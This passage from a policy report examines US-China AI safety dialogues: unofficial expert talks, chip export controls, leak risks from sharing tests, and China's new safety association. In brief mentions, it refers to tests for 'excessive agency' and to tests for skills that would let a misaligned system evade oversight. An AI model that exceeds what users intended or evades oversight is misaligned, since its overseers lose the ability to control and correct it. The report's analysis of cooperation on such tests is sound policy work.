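VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed the idea but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions people must make. For now, the evidence for this agreement is one official's recollection. The evidence for the Lima understanding is stronger because the White House published that understanding.

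Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He did not present AI as a danger the two countries shared. Trump reportedly said both he and Xi wanted regulation, but VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. It is hard to say what American policy on a shared rule would be.

Trade arrangements had moved faster. The Board of Trade that the two countries set up after the Beijing summit first met on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for the same month took place.

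The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 (dates from TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami*, 2026). The United States, as host, has made AI one of the summit's three main subjects. It is emphasising innovation and deregulation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Any talk of frontier risks is therefore more likely in a private meeting between Trump and Xi than in the main sessions.

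## Meetings between experts and the obstacles to them

The two governments rarely met to discuss AI, so Chinese and Western experts talked mostly in unofficial meetings. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Track 1.5 talks are unofficial but include some officials, and in Track 2 talks everyone speaks in a personal capacity.

### Who was talking in 2023

Concordia AI built a database of Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, eight dialogues between 2022 and spring 2024 focused on AI, and only two were mainly about frontier safety. China and the United States alone had more than 40 dialogues on all subjects, but this count isn't directly comparable with the eight, which also cover other Western countries.

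Most participants were experts on foreign policy or the military. Few were scientists or worked in industry, and few specialised in biosecurity or cybersecurity. This limited what the talks could achieve. A retired diplomat may know whether the Chinese government would accept a rule on testing models, but probably not whether the test would detect a dangerous one. The scientists who met at Ditchley and in Beijing were better able to judge such a test, but less able to predict the government's response.

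Western AI companies also held their own meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, attended by people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, a summary of that report, says the Chinese side came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions. The two sides discussed the risks of AI and how to encourage investment in safety research. One participant said officials in the White House, Britain and China had known about the meetings in advance.

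The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that usually works on armed conflicts, led the talks. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. A source told the Financial Times that nobody could set international standards for safety and alignment unless this group of actors agreed. This claim seems exaggerated, because OpenAI could change how it tested its models after a meeting, while a Tsinghua professor could only pass on what he had heard to the companies that built most of China's models.

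### How private talks might influence a government

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) wrote *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who organise such meetings. They hoped that participants would leave understanding the risks better and persuade their own institutions to act. They also saw the meetings as a step towards formal agreements, which governments find easier to negotiate once experts have worked out the details. International networks of experts seem to have helped nuclear arms control in this way.

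Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties than American participants, as Soviet scientists did at the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Such ties help participants reach officials but limit what they can say at meetings.

Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* describes public discussions of these talks as often "extremely fuzzy" about how "building trust" produces results. The criticism is serious because Founders Pledge is sympathetic to the talks and recommends funding FAR.AI, which supports the scientists' dialogues.

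Guest and colleagues do describe one fairly precise mechanism. Developers in each country may avoid costly safety measures because they expect their rivals to carry on without them. A published summary of a meeting can show each side that the other is worried too. Some invented numbers illustrate how this could change a decision. Suppose a company gains 4 if it and its rival both delay a risky model, loses 2 if it delays alone, and gains nothing if it does not delay. If it thinks the rival will delay with probability p, its expected gain from delaying is:

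4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2

This is positive if p is more than one third. A meeting that raised the company's estimate of p from 20 to 40 per cent would therefore change its decision, even if nobody's goals had changed.

But if the company could gain 6 by racing ahead while its rival waited, not delaying would be worth 6p, which is 2 more than delaying however much the company trusts its rival. Only a penalty for racing would change its decision, and private experts can recommend one but can't impose it. People who disagree about the value of dialogue often disagree about which of these two situations China and the United States are in.

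### Chips and Chinese distrust

In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, the equipment for making them and supercomputing technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. A year later it closed loopholes in those rules to limit China's ability to buy or make chips of military importance, according to the law firm's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The US government announced the changes on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi presented his Global AI Governance Initiative.

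The controls made it harder for Chinese listeners to trust American talk of safety. Limits on the computing power used for training would slow Chinese companies whether the reason was safety or rivalry. In a September 2026 article, *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Kimmel mentions a Chinese state media commentary that accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Kimmel also thinks Beijing might see proposals for a training pause as a covert way to contain China. This distrust is understandable, but Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin still signed the Ditchley demands in the same month as the second set of controls.

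The dispute over chips also harmed the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. An essay in China-US Focus also says that government talks on AI tend to stall over restrictions and sanctions, and recommends more use of Track 2.

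One proposed solution is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer says that the United States rejected this in 2024 and should do so again. The exchange would be hard to make fair, because the United States could not easily recover chips after delivery and would struggle to check whether China had kept its commitments.

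The other approach is to leave chips off the agenda. Kimmel wants to keep export controls in the economic talks, and Siddiqui and colleagues excluded the most sensitive subjects from their search for promising topics. This is easier in unofficial meetings, because the participants have no power to lift controls.

### What could leak

Governments and companies also worry that their experts will reveal sensitive information. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish between revealing how to build a more capable system and revealing how capable a country's systems already are. The first is difficult to avoid. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described earlier, makes a model easier to control but also more useful to whoever owns it, including an army. An expert who explains where a laboratory is investing may also reveal what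 it can already do.

It is unclear whether knowing more about a rival makes a race more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which it does, and a newer one in which it does only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. They think the usual national security concern, that a rival could exploit the information, is a stronger reason for caution.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed way to judge a topic, based on whether joint work would advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. The table applies this reasoning to a common standard for reporting AI incidents and to joint tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

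| Risk | Standard for reporting incidents | Joint cyberattack tests |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI everywhere | Very low, since experts write down what they already know | Low, since measuring a skill does not directly improve it |
| Helping a rival catch up | Very low, for the same reason | High, if testers share ways to get the best performance from a model |
| Exposing other secrets | Low, if the standard leaves out sensitive details | High, since realistic tests may reveal weaknesses in real networks |
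| Sabotage | Very low, since nobody gets access to a system | Moderate, since testers may need access to models and test software |

Experts from both countries would write the incident standard by agreeing on what counts as an incident, what a developer should report and who should receive the report. They could do this without discussing real incidents. The main danger is that one country would shape the standard to favour its own companies, as governments and companies have often done with technical standards.

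This kind of work already has a precedent. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation, published two standards for testing the security of generative AI and large language models. Their writers and reviewers included people from the Chinese companies Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent and the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. The generative AI standard included five tests for "excessive agency", meaning that a system does more than its users intended.

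The cyberattack tests are much harder to share. To find out how much harm a model could do, a tester must draw out its best performance, and a technique that does this in a test will usually work outside it too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some reasoning models. If an American tester taught a Chinese colleague a better technique, the colleague's laboratory could use it the next day. Anyone trying to build a cyberweapon could also use the test scores to measure their progress.

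Other tests are less sensitive. Guest and Williams think experts could safely share technical details of tests for skills that would help a misaligned system evade oversight. If they are right, experts can share more about loss of control than about weapons. Loss of control was also the danger that Chinese and Western experts most clearly agreed on in 2023.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI laboratories can't always explain their safety methods without also revealing what makes their systems capable.

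Bucknall and colleagues relied on their own judgment of the risks rather than a count of leaks, and some of them had reasons to conclude that some topics were safe. Two work at the Safe AI Forum, which helps run the scientists' dialogues, and a third, Bengio, is one of the dialogues' convenors.

### Political cost at home

Experts can damage their careers by meeting people from a rival country. The day after the Financial Times report, the conservative American news site The Virginia Star published *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024), which described the Geneva meetings as covert and Tsinghua as backed by the Chinese Communist Party. "Covertly" was misleading, since the White House reportedly knew about the talks. But an AI company that depends on goodwill in Congress has good reason to avoid such headlines.

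The drawbacks for Chinese participants are harder to document, since their critics are more likely to complain to them privately. But some official suspicion was public. In September 2023, between the two Geneva meetings, China's minister of state security, who heads the country's main intelligence agency, wrote that generative AI such as ChatGPT was often "an important tool for cognitive and public opinion warfare". A Chinese professor who met ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, that autumn may therefore have drawn such suspicion.

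Organisers have tried to reduce these problems through confidentiality. Guest and colleagues suggest keeping secret who said what, and perhaps who attended. They also recommend inviting people from other countries, so that a meeting looks less like private negotiation with an adversary, and finding funders whom neither side sees as partisan. Secrecy can backfire, as it did in Geneva, where it became the focus of the story. The scientists at Ditchley instead published their names and conclusions, which gave critics less to expose.

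### Travel, visas and research rules

Both governments have made it harder for experts to travel to these meetings. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that it believes support China's military. In July 2023 China broadened its anti-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security, without clearly defining what those were. A foreign researcher could reasonably have worried that asking detailed questions about a Chinese model might fall under the law.

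Chinese authorities also worry about leaks. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they were discouraging leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers from visiting the United States, partly because travelers might reveal secrets about China's progress. Anyone who went anyway had to tell the authorities beforehand and brief them afterwards.

Research-security rules apply even to experts who do not travel. Before working with someone in a rival country, academics may have to check the person's military links, look for the institution on sanctions lists, and consult the US list of export-controlled goods and technologies. Bucknall and colleagues criticise such checks for depending too little on the particular technology. A professor might therefore get the same advice about a harmless reporting standard as about a cyberattack test, and decide that neither is worth the trouble.

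However, these rules had not stopped joint research. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, American AI safety papers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, though most have no foreign co-author.

The science and technology agreement between the US and China was also in doubt. The two governments had signed it in 1979 and usually renewed it every five years, but they extended it by only six months in August 2023 and again in February 2024, then let it lapse that August. In December 2024 they agreed on a new five-year version, which covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI. Professors don't need the agreement to write a paper together, so its direct effect on AI safety was probably small. But it would have been an obvious framework for joint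 research between government laboratories, and the new version largely rules that out for AI.

A common remedy is to meet in a third country. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore and Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both China and the United States. This can work even for companies under American sanctions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 consensus lists researchers from Huawei, which has been on an American trade blacklist since 2019, as well as from Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Ant Group.

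### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, but China had no equivalent. A Western institute that wanted to compare test results had to choose among several Chinese laboratories, universities and ministries without knowing which could represent the country.

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association alongside the Paris AI summit. Some accounts give June 2025, perhaps because *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the first detailed study of the association, came out that month. The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, the former deputy foreign minister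 who signed the Beijing red lines. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua.

Singer and colleagues found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its leaders said they had government support, and Singer and colleagues found this credible, but its exact relationship to the state was unclear. A foreign institute could therefore talk to the association without knowing whether it was dealing with the Chinese government.

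The association is some of the best evidence that private contacts can lead to institutional change. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of Chinese experts who had worried about AI since the late 2010s and gained influence partly through activities such as attending the Bletchley summit and signing the statement on extinction. But Singer and colleagues also think the government backed the association mostly because it wanted a role in international discussions. The experts' contacts probably helped create the association, but this does not show that China's leaders shared their fears.

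By June 2025, the United States had become the less certain partner. The Trump administration had renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Singer and colleagues were unsure about its future.

### Language

Interpreters have to choose between "safety" and "security" every time a Chinese speaker says *anquan*. Even careful writers can use both for the same thing. Bucknall and colleagues call the pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 "safety-focused", but translate its title in their bibliography as "Artificial Intelligence Security Commitment".

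Kimmel warns that an agreement means little if the two countries define its terms differently, and gives Xi's call in July 2026 for "secure and controllable" AI as an example. Guest and colleagues recommend good translators and a shared glossary. They also suggest that experts could learn to cooperate by writing the glossary together. A glossary would help scientists who misunderstand each other, but it wouldn't help when officials want to keep a phrase vague so that both countries can sign.

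### The case against dialogue

Some American critics think these talks help China more than they reduce any risk. Kimmel explains their argument that China can use long negotiations to delay changes it dislikes and to look like a responsible power, while giving up very little. Guest and Williams mention a related complaint among American policymakers, that the United States has to make concessions just to get China to take part.

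Others say that China will make commitments and then ignore them. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage. The agreement did not last, and was nearly impossible to enforce because it depended on proving the thief's intention. Kimmel also describes how, when an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. A hotline for AI accidents could fail in the same way.

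Kimmel accepts many of these points but thinks they justify narrower talks rather than no talks. The two governments will never agree about censorship, for example, but neither wants a terrorist to get help with a biological weapon.

The argument about delay is weak for unofficial talks. The United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, the month of both the second Geneva meeting and the Ditchley meeting, so these talks evidently did not hold it back. The complaint about words without action has more support. The head of Zhipu signed the Beijing red lines in 2024, and two years later his company had still not published a safety framework. But several Western companies also weakened their promises in those years, so Zhipu's record is a reason to distrust promises by AI companies in general.

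Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. Seven were former American officials who had dealt with China, and six had taken part in unofficial dialogues or worked on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The former officials may have been discouraged by years of failed talks, while people who keep attending unofficial dialogues are likely to believe in them. Kimmel found the respondents through personal contacts and referrals, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

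Kimmel gave some of the highest combined scores for feasibility and value to talks on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and on dangers from terrorists and other non-state groups. Researchers at Tsinghua had suggested something similar after the 2023 summit. Wang's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* recommends subjects such as crime and terrorism, on which the two countries' interests are closer than on defence.

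A careless expert could also reveal a great deal when discussing these subjects. Singer therefore argues that the two sides should discuss how to organise red teams, but not the prompts the teams use to extract dangerous information or the specialist biological knowledge they put into models. The two sides could also discuss protections outside the model, such as better physical security at biological laboratories.

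### What had changed by late 2026

Some obstacles had shrunk. Concordia AI now counted 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel, although this figure may not be directly comparable with the earlier eight. China now had an organisation for foreign institutes to contact. Trump and Xi had put AI on their agenda, so an American expert who met Chinese scientists could point out that the president was doing the same. Singer thought that recognition of extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". He noted that Jack Clark of Anthropic had found Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on such risks similar to his own company's.

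The danger of leaks had probably grown, because there was more to leak. According to Singer, by May 2026 models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found software weaknesses that experts had missed for decades. As models improve, discussing cyberattacks becomes more urgent, but a shared testing technique also becomes more valuable to a rival.

The US both loosened and tightened its chip policy during 2026. In January, the government stopped presuming that it would refuse to let certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, be exported to China, and began considering each application individually if the exporter met certain security requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

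On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the bureau released a much stricter rule on renting chips. Chinese companies could previously use American chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

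The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of these chips. At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, they would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which Biden's order had required companies to report. The rule therefore affects Chinese companies that rent far less computing power than it takes to train a leading model.

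The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, with an exception for many recipients headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Singapore can still host Chinese and American scientists, but it now has its own dispute with Washington over chip policy.

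The bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also negotiated the new AI dialogue with China. Kimmel's advice to keep chips out of the safety talks will be hard to follow when the same department is responsible for both.
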